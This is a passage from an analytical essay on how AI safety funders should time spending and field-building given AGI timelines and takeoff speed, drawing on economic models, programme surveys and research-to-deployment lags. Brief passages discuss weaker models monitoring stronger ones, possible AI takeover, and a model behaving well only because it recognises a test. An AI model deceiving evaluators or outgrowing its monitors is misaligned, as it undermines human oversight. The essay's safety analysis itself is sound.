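A funder can bet on AGI arriving late by saving money, even if AGI will probably arrive soon, but the model rarely supports this. The bet is worthwhile only if the discount rate is low and success is very unlikely now but could become much more likely after a few decades of preparation. Influence must also either stay fairly cheap or matter little.

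Cook and Corlouer's example has a median AGI date of 2030, a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, an *l* of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.5%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 more units of preparedness, which would take about 27 years if every year added as much as the one worked out above. Spending quickly has little effect by 2030, so the funder saves for the less likely worlds in which there is enough time. But if preparedness can't reach the steep part of the curve this century, the funder no longer has that reason to save, and steadier spending is better.

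Conversely, a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should sometimes spend quickly in case it comes sooner, for example when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence fades fast or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to investigate this bet because the opportunity to make it exists only now.

### Recruiting people or putting them to work

Cook and Corlouer's model can't rank field-building against direct research, however good its inputs are, because it combines skilled researchers and their findings into a single stock, *R*. A grant that trains ten people might add as much to *R* as a grant that produces ten useful papers, but only the people can do more research next year and train others.

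Their second model has two stocks. One is capacity, such as skills, people and trust, which grows over time. The other is work that is useful immediately but loses value, such as safety measures on current AI systems. The funder can convert capacity into immediately useful work, which Cook and Corlouer call "crunching". Capacity grows 40% a year at first and 20% later, while the immediately useful work keeps only 37% of its value after two years. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the funder should crunch 5–10% of capacity each year, and with later medians at most about 3%. Crunching is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.

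This resembles Ord's advice to build capacity first, but capacity grows automatically in the model. The model doesn't include a choice between recruiting and research, and it combines people, money and knowledge into one stock. The distribution of arrival dates also assigns very little probability to the next few years, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a higher probability would raise the initial spending rate.

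Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, separate people from money. A social movement has members and capital, and it can use both for recruitment or for direct work. Members leave or die at a steady rate. The main results apply to a "patient" movement, one for which

*δ* < *r* − *g* × *k*

where *δ* is the yearly discount rate, including the risk of losing everything, *r* is the return on capital, *g* is the growth in what a worker can produce, and *k* measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. In one numerical example, Sempere used a 6% return, 3% growth and a *k* of 1.1. A movement would then be patient if its discount rate were below 2.7%.

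A patient movement's membership eventually stops growing, with constant shares of members recruiting and doing direct work. Its spending keeps growing, and nearly all the money ends up going to whichever of these activities is the one where money better replaces labour. If that activity is recruitment, the movement reaches a state that Sempere and Trammell compare to a Ponzi scheme.

The limit on a movement's size depends on recruitment becoming very hard. For example, a movement that can never recruit more than 500 people a year, whatever it spends, and loses 5% of its members annually will settle at 10,000 members. If it could always buy more recruits, it could keep growing, and recruitment would be worth more. Sempere acknowledged that only evidence from real movements could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

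Dickens objected that the model accounts for members leaving but not for donors taking their money with them when they lose interest. Trammell answered that such losses simply lower the return on capital and make a real movement more likely to be impatient. If 2% of the money were lost this way each year, the threshold in the example would fall from 2.7% to 0.7%.

AI timelines probably make the movement impatient anyway. Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years is equivalent to a risk of about 4.5% a year. If money and recruits lose their value when transformative AI arrives, that risk alone exceeds the 2.7% threshold. Even people who share his fairly long timelines therefore can't rely on the results for patient movements. The long-run results also take a long time to appear. In an example from an earlier version, the share of members doing direct work fell by about 0.8% a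 year, so it would take more than 80 years to halve.

Sempere and Trammell leave out direct work that lowers existential risk, as well as research that makes later work more efficient. Alignment research aims to do the first and often does the second. Readers also pointed out that visible successes attract members, which would favour direct work over explicit recruitment.

Dickens made a rough attempt at the missing comparison when a reader asked how his first model would apply to labour. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that work on building capacity returned 20%, and that the median date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Letting researchers keep working after their first decade gave much the same plan, but he wasn't sure he had modelled this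 correctly.

His result largely follows from starting the field at 1% of the size it needs to reach. At 20% a year, growing a hundredfold takes about 25 years, which is nearly all the time before 2050. In five years the field would reach only 2.5% of the required size. A field that already had half the necessary labour could get there in four years. Any answer for 2026 therefore depends on how much more labour is needed for alignment, which nobody knows.

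### Other limits of the 2022 model

Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it leaves out research their funder doesn't pay for. If universities and companies eventually do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that influence can't delay AGI, although delay is the main purpose of some policy work, such as MIRI's. They expect this omission to matter little if AGI is near. The model also leaves out any speedup in safety research from more capable AI.

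In the model, spending also has the same returns every year. But in 2022, funders seemed to lack the staff to assess more projects, and grants that start new organisations could raise the returns later. The model has about 40 inputs, and the program that solves it doesn't always find the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer couldn't readily explain why the best spending rate rose both when research became easier to divide among many people and when it became more sequential. They planned to investigate the second case, which matters for theoretical work that requires many steps in sequence.

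Trammell raised a different problem, which is that a single funder can plan the whole budget but several funders have to anticipate one another. A funder that expects the others to spend quickly may do better by saving, and a model of this soon becomes too complicated to solve. Cook thought the community shared enough of a common goal that treating it as a single funder was reasonable.

### What has changed since 2022

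The dates in the table of spending rates are easy to misread now because a 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Their other cases were 18 and 28 years away. Ord's median of 2038 is about 12 years away, between the first two rows. Lifland and colleagues forecast shorter timelines than any case in the table.

The funding figure is also out of date. Cook based his estimate of $4 billion on $32.3 billion committed to effective altruism, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks later. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. A tenfold increase raises it to 0.67 and makes much faster spending worthwhile.

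An increase in safety funding is now more likely than a shortage. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk, the head of Manifund expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work soon. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but the money depends on AI companies doing well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One of the people he consulted suggested that this might be tolerable, since funding would be worth much less if AI progress had stalled. By the same reasoning, AI shares are a sensible place for savings, since they should rise most if AI arrives early and the money is needed soonest.

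Donors still disagree about whether to save at all. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that donors should spend most of their money while AI is rapidly improving itself, rather than treat AGI as a deadline. According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30–50% would be better. Ignoring investment returns, her range works out to roughly 10–18% a year from August 2026, and MacAskill's estimate to about 1.5%.

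Carol N argues mainly that other future donors already hold AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all funding. If they wait until their investments grow tenfold, their $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion-dollar total, because everyone else's shares have grown as well. If a donor's impact depends on their share of funding, as it roughly does with logarithmic returns, waiting makes the gift about 50 times less effective. She also argues that new organisations need years to learn what works, and that people may have little control left by the time MacAskill wants to spend.

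The tenfold return therefore doesn't settle the question, because a donor's money has to grow faster than other donors' money, not just faster than the stock market. MacAskill's best reply is that money may buy far more research once AI systems can do it, but Cook assumes the reverse by using a low exponent for the warning period. Even if MacAskill is right, the effect would have to be very large to make up for a fiftyfold disadvantage, though that figure depends on most of the expected money reaching safety work. MacAskill also makes an exception for early grants that help donors spend more effectively later, which would cover grants to many of the new organisations that Carol N wants to fund.

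Near the critical period, computing power may be scarcer than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's main case, giving safety research extra computing power early on, at customers' expense, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much safety researchers can learn from extra computing power, but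 they suggest that a donor's savings would do little near the critical period unless an AI company were willing to sell that computing power or use it for safety itself.

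## How long indirect work has taken to pay off

Most of these models need an estimate of how quickly indirect work produces results, and their builders largely guessed. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) went through the steps for one common project, a local AI safety group. The stage lengths here are from his hypothetical example, and the dates are for a group that starts in December 2026.

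| Stage | Years | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers develop a solid set of programmes | 2 | 2028 |
| They expand the group | 2 | 2030 |
| They run it at full size | 5 | 2035 |
| The last members become capable researchers | 5 | 2040 |
| Those members do effective research | 5 | 2045 |

The group needs a total of nineteen years to have its full effect, but its payoff lag is shorter. The first members to join the full-size group become capable after nine years, and a few people from the trial period may be ready sooner. If members join at a steady rate, the group will have done about 18% of its research by the end of 2038, the year of Ord's median forecast, and half by the end of 2040.

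Leong concluded that the time crunch for building the movement might already have come in 2022, even if the crunch for technical research was still ahead. Organisers could save years by approaching established researchers, but he expected this to be harder because younger people have more time and are more open to new ideas.

Thomas Woodside replied that if timelines were short, the crunch was already over. If AGI was five years away, he expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all", and even if it was ten years away, he thought the best time had probably passed. He made an exception for outreach to technology executives, policymakers and working AI researchers. Aaron Scher agreed, and thought a competition to write better arguments for graduate-level researchers could still be useful in the last five years before AGI. Leong later added a note accepting that the crunch might be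 over, and said the post was mainly for people with longer timelines.

Another commenter, Justis, questioned whether training takes five years. He thought, though he wasn't sure, that many leading safety researchers had done useful work almost immediately or after about a year. If training takes about a year and the other stages stay the same, the first members of the full-size group would be useful after five years instead of nine.

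### From newcomer to researcher

In 2025, an organiser of the University of Chicago's AI safety group estimated that a beginner probably needs three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. Giving a very junior student their first research project might shorten this by about a year. The organiser admitted to being biased, because they thought short timelines much less likely than most organisers did.

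In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) is more optimistic about indirect work. She makes grants for it at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Someone replying to the essay reported that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. On that view, short timelines mainly weaken the case for working with much younger people, such as high-school students.

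These estimates differ partly because they measure from different starting points. In Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015, for example, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, began doing some on the side in 2022 with the help of a grant, and took part in MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The delay was about seven years counting from the gift of the book, but only months counting from MATS.

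Programmes look fast when they recruit people at the end of a long preparation. Such programmes are good investments when time is short, but they depend on earlier, slower work that helped prepare those people. A funder who pays only for the last step will eventually run short of candidates, though this may not matter if the critical period comes before then.

Bergal chose the careers she describes, and acknowledges that they aren't a representative sample. In 2023, her team also surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded, and a quarter named a university group. But the team found some of these people through the same kinds of organisations it was asking about, and respondents knew who was running the survey. The survey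 also had little chance of reaching people who attended a university group for a term and lost interest. The results are decent evidence that such programmes influence people who stay in the field, but they can't show what fraction of participants stay.

### What training programmes have achieved

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it offered places on the 2022 course to 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. About two years later, it looked up all 342 online, sent them a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. This suggests that many people can enter the field within two years, though it doesn't show whether their work has reduced the risk.

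Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied. BlueDot Impact believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost roughly £440 a student, which works out to about £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

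Timelines affect how much each of these groups matters. Suppose the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, which adds about 42 years of work, and that all 20 of the others joined only because of it. If the critical period starts ten years after they join, the 20 add 200 years of work, and the head start for the 85 makes up less than a fifth of the total benefit. If it starts after three years, the 20 add only 60 years, and the head start makes up about 40%. Getting people into the field sooner is therefore more valuable, relative to recruiting people who would not otherwise have joined, when timelines are short.

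In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, most of whom had finished between several months and about two years earlier. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Most had not started as beginners, since 60% had a master's degree or a PhD. A quarter reported that MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month, and 10% by more than six months.

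Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were, rather than 78%. MATS has since said in a recruitment notice that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field, but it doesn't explain there how it counted them. In its analysis of another alumni survey, from 2025, MATS warns that people who are engaged and successful are more likely to answer, and that their opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

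The success rates of MATS and BlueDot lack a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Both programmes choose applicants who seem talented and motivated, and many of them would have found another way into the field. A programme could learn more by following the applicants it narrowly rejected, or by choosing at random among those it considers equally good. If 80% of participants and 60% of rejected applicants were working on AI safety two years later, the programme would have changed the careers of about one participant in five.

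### How fast the field has grown

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people were working full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand in 2025. The later figure is based on McAleese (2025), whose *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations and estimates their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He counted about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Growth rates calculated from these sources differ widely.

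| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve for technical staff, 2010–2025 | 21% |
| McAleese's two counts of technical staff, 2022 and 2025 | 26% |
| McAleese's two counts of all staff, 2022 and 2025 | 40% |
| 80,000 Hours' figures, 2017–2025 | About 54% |

The fitted curve probably understates growth. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many safety staff as it has today, so he counted 30 people at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. A commenter who was around in 2015 thought the entire field had at most 30 researchers that year, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Starting from 30 gives growth of about 35% a year.

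Comparing 2022 with 2025 may overstate the field's growth, because McAleese's later list includes organisations he missed the first time. A commenter noticed that his estimates for past years were higher in the second list, and suggested that he might now be missing a third to a half of the field.

If McAleese's total of 1,100 is incomplete, that would also help explain why it is so close to 80,000 Hours' figure of nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in full-time AI safety roles. If the total were complete, nearly everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot Impact says that a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, so it must be using a broader definition, a more recent count, or both. It also says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

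Even the lower growth rates suggest that many people moved faster than Leong's chain. Nearly two-thirds of the technical organisations on McAleese's list began in 2022 or later, and by 2025 they were employing researchers. But recruiters didn't cause all of this growth. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made many people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to this interest, although it thinks the field would have grown much less without active recruitment and training. To calculate how growth compounds, a planner needs to know how much of it recruiters caused, and none of these figures isolates that part.

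### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to compare field-building programmes while accounting for how long people take to produce research. It set out its method for university and school programmes in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and built similar models for professionals. The models count "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The scientist works on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool. For each participant, the model calculates

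research years = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) d*t*

over the 60 years after the programme starts. Here *s* is the value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's, with a professor counting as 10 and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1, and *a* is their ability. The terms inside the integral are the time they spend on research, its relevance to safety, their productivity relative to its peak, the discount for later research, and the chance that they still work in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

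In a simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. If research years are not discounted and no one leaves AI, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

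The models for real programmes show how much of the estimated benefit depends on research done years later. The last two columns give research years per $1 million before and after adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount on later research.

| Programme | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | High-school students | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course on AI safety | Undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
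| Research stipends | Undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |
| Group at a top university | Undergraduates and PhD students | 2,800 | 140 |
| Prize contest | Professionals and PhD students | 5,500 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | Professionals and PhD students | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | Professionals and PhD students | 394,000 | 29,000 |

The adjustments reduce the value of the high-school fellowship about 70-fold, but the university group's only 20-fold, because its PhD students begin research soon. The value of the professional programmes falls about 14-fold. For comparison, paying a highly productive scientist to do relevant safety research for a year scores 170.

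The discount on later research has the largest effect on these totals. The Center treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it comes later, so one year of work today is worth as much as six years of work done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. The main argument for this discount is neglectedness. Young research fields often grow exponentially, and the Center thought starting one a year earlier might leave it with 20% more researchers. It also considered 30% plausible, and noted that shorter timelines would raise the rate.

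A higher discount rate favours professionals over students, and students close to finishing their training over younger ones. At very high rates, the university group is the best of the four student programmes. At very low rates, it is tied for last, and the undergraduate stipends rank above every other programme, including those for professionals. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once researchers have better models to study should therefore favour programmes for younger people more than someone who thinks early research is especially valuable, even if they agree about everything else.

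The Center's 20% annual discount can be combined with the risk that transformative AI arrives first, assuming research is worth nothing after that. Ord's forecast implies a risk of about 4.5% a year, which together with the discount makes one year of work today worth about 8.5 years of work eight years from now. If there is instead a 50% chance of AI arriving within two years, and the same yearly risk continues, one year of work today is worth about 95 years of work eight years from now. In that case, a programme for undergraduates would need to cost extraordinarily little to compete with one for working researchers.

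But the scores are far less certain than the effect of the discount. The Center calls most of its inputs first-pass guesses, and it couldn't check its inputs for the Atlas Fellowship with the main organisers. Estimates of a programme's benefit can differ a thousandfold between plausible views about which research is relevant. The social event cost $5,200 and supposedly added 150 research years, because the model assumes each attendee's research improves very slightly over many years. The assumed improvement is so small that nobody would notice if it were actually ten times smaller, or zero. The models also count only technical research, so programmes get no credit for training policy staff.

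### How organisers changed their plans in 2025

In early 2025, some student organisers reached similar conclusions from forecasts alone. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* (2025), based partly on discussions at a workshop for organisers, recommends prioritising graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. It advises groups to approach professors, run selective training for people who are already highly skilled, and hold small gatherings rather than large events. It also says that if a technically skilled student can't contribute to technical research within three years, the group should consider steering them towards AI governance, which has less existing research to learn.

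The advice for organisers also includes finding and training successors, because timelines could be longer than they expect and handing over an existing group is much easier than restarting a defunct one. This takes little time from an organiser who expects AI soon, and it keeps Leong's slower chain going in case that forecast is wrong.

Georgia Tech's group planned to spend less time training new undergraduates and more time building teams of capable people to work on real problems. In the previous year it had taught its introductory course to 16 groups of six to eight students. More than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged. The course was therefore a good way to find committed people, but inefficient if the organisers had only a few years.

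One commenter objected that the advice overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates will often be more promising over a two-year period. This is a reasonable objection to judging readiness by age or degree. An undergraduate who can leave college for a research job next month may contribute sooner than a doctoral student with three years left on an unrelated thesis. Adam Kaufman, one of the people in Bergal's essay, joined a reading group at Harvard, entered MATS, then took time off from his degree to work at Redwood Research.

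Organisers also give up time they could spend on their own research. One organiser regretted much of the time they spent starting an AI safety club in college, because it took time away from building skills and experience for direct work, where they thought they had achieved significantly more. They advised other organisers with shortening timelines to consider putting their own careers first. The 2025 advice is also that organisers should not give up full-time research to do more organising, because the most impactful careers to come out of university groups have often been the organisers' own.

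Bergal takes nearly the opposite view, that many of the people whom large safety organisations are hiring would do more good by founding or joining organisations that build capacity. Both views could be right about different people. A student who runs a club may recruit only a few others, most of whom need years of training, whereas an experienced researcher who starts a fellowship can find people who need little more training. Organisers also find it hard to judge their own clubs. They may never learn what former members went on to do, and although they know what they achieved in their own jobs, running the club may have helped them get those jobs.

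### How long research takes to reach a deployed model

Training a researcher reduces the risk only if they then produce something other people use, which adds a second lag. The length of this lag varies across three well-known safety methods.

| Method | First paper | Use in a released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
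| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour, then trained the system to do what people preferred. They tested this on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI researchers applied the idea to a language model in 2019, and to summarising text in 2020. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of models trained this way to follow instructions, the default on its API. Some customers had been using trial versions for more than a year, so the method took about three and a half years to reach its first users. Part of that delay came from waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way.

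Constitutional AI built on that work. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI system then does much of the judging that people used to do. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and three months later released Claude, which it had trained this way. Constitutional classifiers are separate programs that use written rules to block requests for dangerous help, such as help with biological weapons. They protect against misuse but don't change the model's own goals. Anthropic published them in January 2025 and used them to protect Claude Opus 4 that May.

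The two short lags are short partly because they are counted from publication, and Anthropic had been working on both methods before it published them. Its researchers also didn't need to persuade another company to adopt them. The later methods could also rely on years of earlier research. Learning from human preferences made models more helpful to paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt it. A method that doesn't improve the product may take much longer to be adopted.

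All three methods are also successes. In May 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed making AI systems safer by having two of them debate each other in front of a human judge. Six years later, researchers were still running experiments to learn when debate helps a judge reach the right answer. Other ideas from the same period never got that far. A fair average would include these ideas too. Many of them have not paid off, so the typical idea takes longer than the table suggests and may never pay off.

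For a recruiter, the two lags add up. Suppose a recruiter finds an experienced engineer in December 2026, who takes a year to produce a useful method inside an AI company, and the company adopts it four months later. The recruiter's work would first affect a released model in April 2028. Suppose instead that the recruit is a beginner who needs three years to reach a research organisation and publishes an idea immediately after joining. If that idea takes as long to reach a released model as learning from human preferences did, the effect would come in July 2034. Both would be in time if AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median year, but neither would be if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027 and takeoff is fast.

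## How takeoff speed changes the value of early work

If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the beginner in the last example affects a released model six and a half years after that. Timelines determine how long people have to prepare for dangerous systems. Whether the beginner's work comes too late depends on takeoff speed, which determines how much people can still do once those systems exist.

The lag rule gives no credit to work that finishes after the critical period starts. This is reasonable if takeoff lasts a few weeks, but a longer takeoff needs a second term:

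expected value = *V* × [P(*T* > *L*) + *q* × P(*T* < *L* < *T* + *D*)]

Here *D* is the length of the critical period, and *q* is the share of a project's value that remains if the project finishes partway through that period.

If *D* follows Astral Codex Ten's estimates, takeoff has a 50% chance of lasting less than four years and a 75% chance of lasting less than ten. If it starts at the end of 2027, the beginner has a bit under a 40% chance of finishing before it ends. With *q* at one half, the beginner's project keeps almost a fifth of its value, whereas the original rule gave it none. The experienced engineer, whose method reaches a model in April 2028, has a better than 75% chance of finishing before takeoff ends. If takeoff were expected to last three months, both would be too late, the engineer by only a few weeks.

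### When later researchers can do the work better

During a slow takeoff, researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves, and companies and governments have strong reasons to fund that work. This lowers the value of direct work done now, because later researchers may do the same work better.

In 2023, Paul Christiano wrote that he thought most of the safety community's work was worth a tenth or less of work done closer to a catastrophe. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay by staff at the AI company Conjecture. In his view, as the danger approaches, safety research becomes much more useful, and people invest far more in safety and adapt in other ways. The figure is an impression, given without a calculation, though Ord had made a similar guess in 2014.

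Suppose a researcher has five years left before takeoff, and each year of work during takeoff is worth ten years of work now. How much this tenfold difference matters depends on how long takeoff lasts.

| Length of takeoff | Value of work during takeoff, in years of present work | Share of the researcher's total that comes from the five years before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 67% |
| 1 year | 10 | 33% |
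| 4 years | 40 | 11% |
| 10 years | 100 | 5% |

So two people can accept Christiano's figure and still disagree about whether early research is most of a researcher's lifetime contribution or a small part of it.

Christiano also limited his estimate to "most" work and allowed that the average difference might be smaller. If nine early projects are worth 0.1 each and a tenth is worth 2, the average is 0.29, and the tenth project accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. His estimate therefore supports being selective about early research more than it supports postponing all of it.

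Christiano's forecast has changed a great deal since 2023. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If Christiano is right, the valuable late period has already begun, and his old comment now supports doing direct work immediately.

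Takeoff speed also affects who does the research. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to...*, an essay by a researcher who had come to expect a slow takeoff, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so people who already worry about it would do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies do a lot of work on them. An early researcher should then try to predict which problems companies will neglect.

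The essay predicts that, without encouragement, companies will adopt the simple versions of several well-known ideas, such as using AI systems to help judge other systems' answers or having them debate each other. The prediction was right about AI judging, which Constitutional AI relies on, but debate has developed much more slowly.

In that essay, "slow takeoff" means that AI is already very important before AGI exists, while most forecasts of takeoff speed are about what happens after AGI. By the essay's definition, 2026 already looks like a slow takeoff, since companies are finding alignment problems in their own products and OpenAI has shelved a model because of them. AI could still approach human level gradually and then move past it very quickly. Safety researchers would then share the field with more people than they once expected, but still have little time to study the most dangerous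 systems.

Companies and governments will also be better at solving some problems than others. Forethought thinks a slow takeoff helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics highest and the corruption of human values lowest. Something similar probably applies within alignment. A developer will fix a model that deletes customers' files whether or not any safety researcher has studied the problem, but may not notice when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

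One reader of the takeoff essay objected that ordinary technical research is extremely valuable now even if takeoff is certain to be slow. Society can choose a safer way of building AI only if it knows which way is safer long before anyone builds it. By the time researchers can study the dangerous systems, companies will have settled on a design. This is a good argument for research that compares designs, but not for refining a safeguard that companies would have built anyway.

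### What a slow takeoff adds to field-building and planning

A slow takeoff should make field-building more valuable, although this is an inference from Forethought's writing on institutions and money. Forethought expects institutions to respond better to a slow takeoff because they get more warning and are more likely to have AI systems they can trust to help. It also expects governments and philanthropists to have time to mobilise after takeoff starts. They would need organisations to fund and experienced people to hire.

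Suppose a government responds to a visible danger by offering to pay for 10,000 new researchers, and each experienced researcher can supervise five of them. A field with 1,000 experienced people could absorb 5,000. If recruiters had trained another 200 beforehand, it could absorb 6,000. In a three-month takeoff, the government wouldn't have time to hire anyone, and the 200 would contribute only their own work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) applies a similar idea to supervising AI systems, and suggests that expertise gained now could be worth ten times as much later if AI multiplies it.

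People also need enough time to carry out a plan. In the earlier example, if a demonstration leads to a law at New York's pace, the law comes into force 28 months after the experiment starts. By Astral Codex Ten's estimates, an experiment started on the first day of takeoff would have roughly a 60% chance of producing such a law before takeoff ended. A planner who expects takeoff to last less than a year would put the chance at zero.

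A slow takeoff gives the world more time to change before anyone needs a plan made early. AI could put millions of people out of work, bring different politicians to power and replace today's leading companies. A plan that specifies which official should call which chief executive might be useless by the second year, while a tested method for checking how a data centre uses its chips would probably still work. The case for early planning is therefore strongest for plans that assume little about who will be in charge.

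### When people can use only what is ready

In a takeoff of weeks or a few months, people will have to rely on techniques and agreements that already exist. Demonstrations lose value quickly once takeoff starts. In the earlier example, an experiment took five months to change a developer's decision, which would be too late in a three-month takeoff. A demonstration before takeoff can still work, but the experimenters have to make their case with weaker models that have done less harm.

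Agreements have the same problem, because negotiators can't start from nothing in the middle of a fast takeoff. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that these tools don't exist yet, and AI researcher Ilya Sutskever added that people have to build them before they need them. If takeoff is fast, this indirect work is as urgent as building any safeguard.

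A fast takeoff also makes finished techniques more valuable, provided they work on models much more capable than the ones researchers had when they built them. Forethought notes that the most practical ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to keep stronger ones in check by monitoring behaviour, helping with training and securing important computer systems against attack. These methods become less effective if capabilities rise rapidly, because a monitor that can supervise a model one generation ahead may have to supervise one several generations ahead before engineers can replace it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore test safeguards across the widest capability gap they can arrange, even if that means finishing fewer of them.

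### Why timelines and takeoff speed go together

Forethought gives two reasons for linking a late arrival of AI with a slow takeoff. Considering an earlier arrival without also reconsidering the forecast of takeoff speed can therefore be misleading.

A late takeoff should be slower than an early one, partly because whatever makes human-level AI hard to reach would also slow progress beyond it. Companies will also probably automate the fastest ways of improving AI first. Software researchers can try a new idea within days, while a chip factory takes years to build, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on factories.

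Suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, as are fast and slow takeoff, and that a training programme will be useful unless AI arrives early and takeoff is fast. If takeoff speed is independent of timelines, the programme has a 75% chance of being useful, which falls to 50% if its funder becomes certain that AI will arrive early. Now suppose instead that the chance of a fast takeoff is 70% if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. The programme's chance of being useful then starts at 65% and falls to 30% when the funder becomes certain of early arrival. The programme has lost more than half its value, but a funder who kept the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% would think it had lost only a third.

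The link between late arrival and slow takeoff also makes direct work done now less valuable in late scenarios. If AI arrives late, other people have more years to do the research, and if takeoff is slow, they can do more of it during that period. Both effects reduce what one more researcher adds today.

OpenAI suggested the opposite link in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 strategy statement. It thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely because they would leave less of a "compute overhang", spare computing power that a new AI system could use at once. If developers build AGI when chips are scarce, they can't immediately run millions of copies or train a much larger successor. OpenAI's leaders considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination.

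The two arguments assume different causes of delay. Forethought is probably right if AI arrives late because it is hard to build, but OpenAI's argument is stronger if the delay happens because people stopped working on AI for ten years while factories kept producing chips. OpenAI had a commercial interest in believing that building AGI quickly was safer. Readers noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the computing power available for a fast takeoff.

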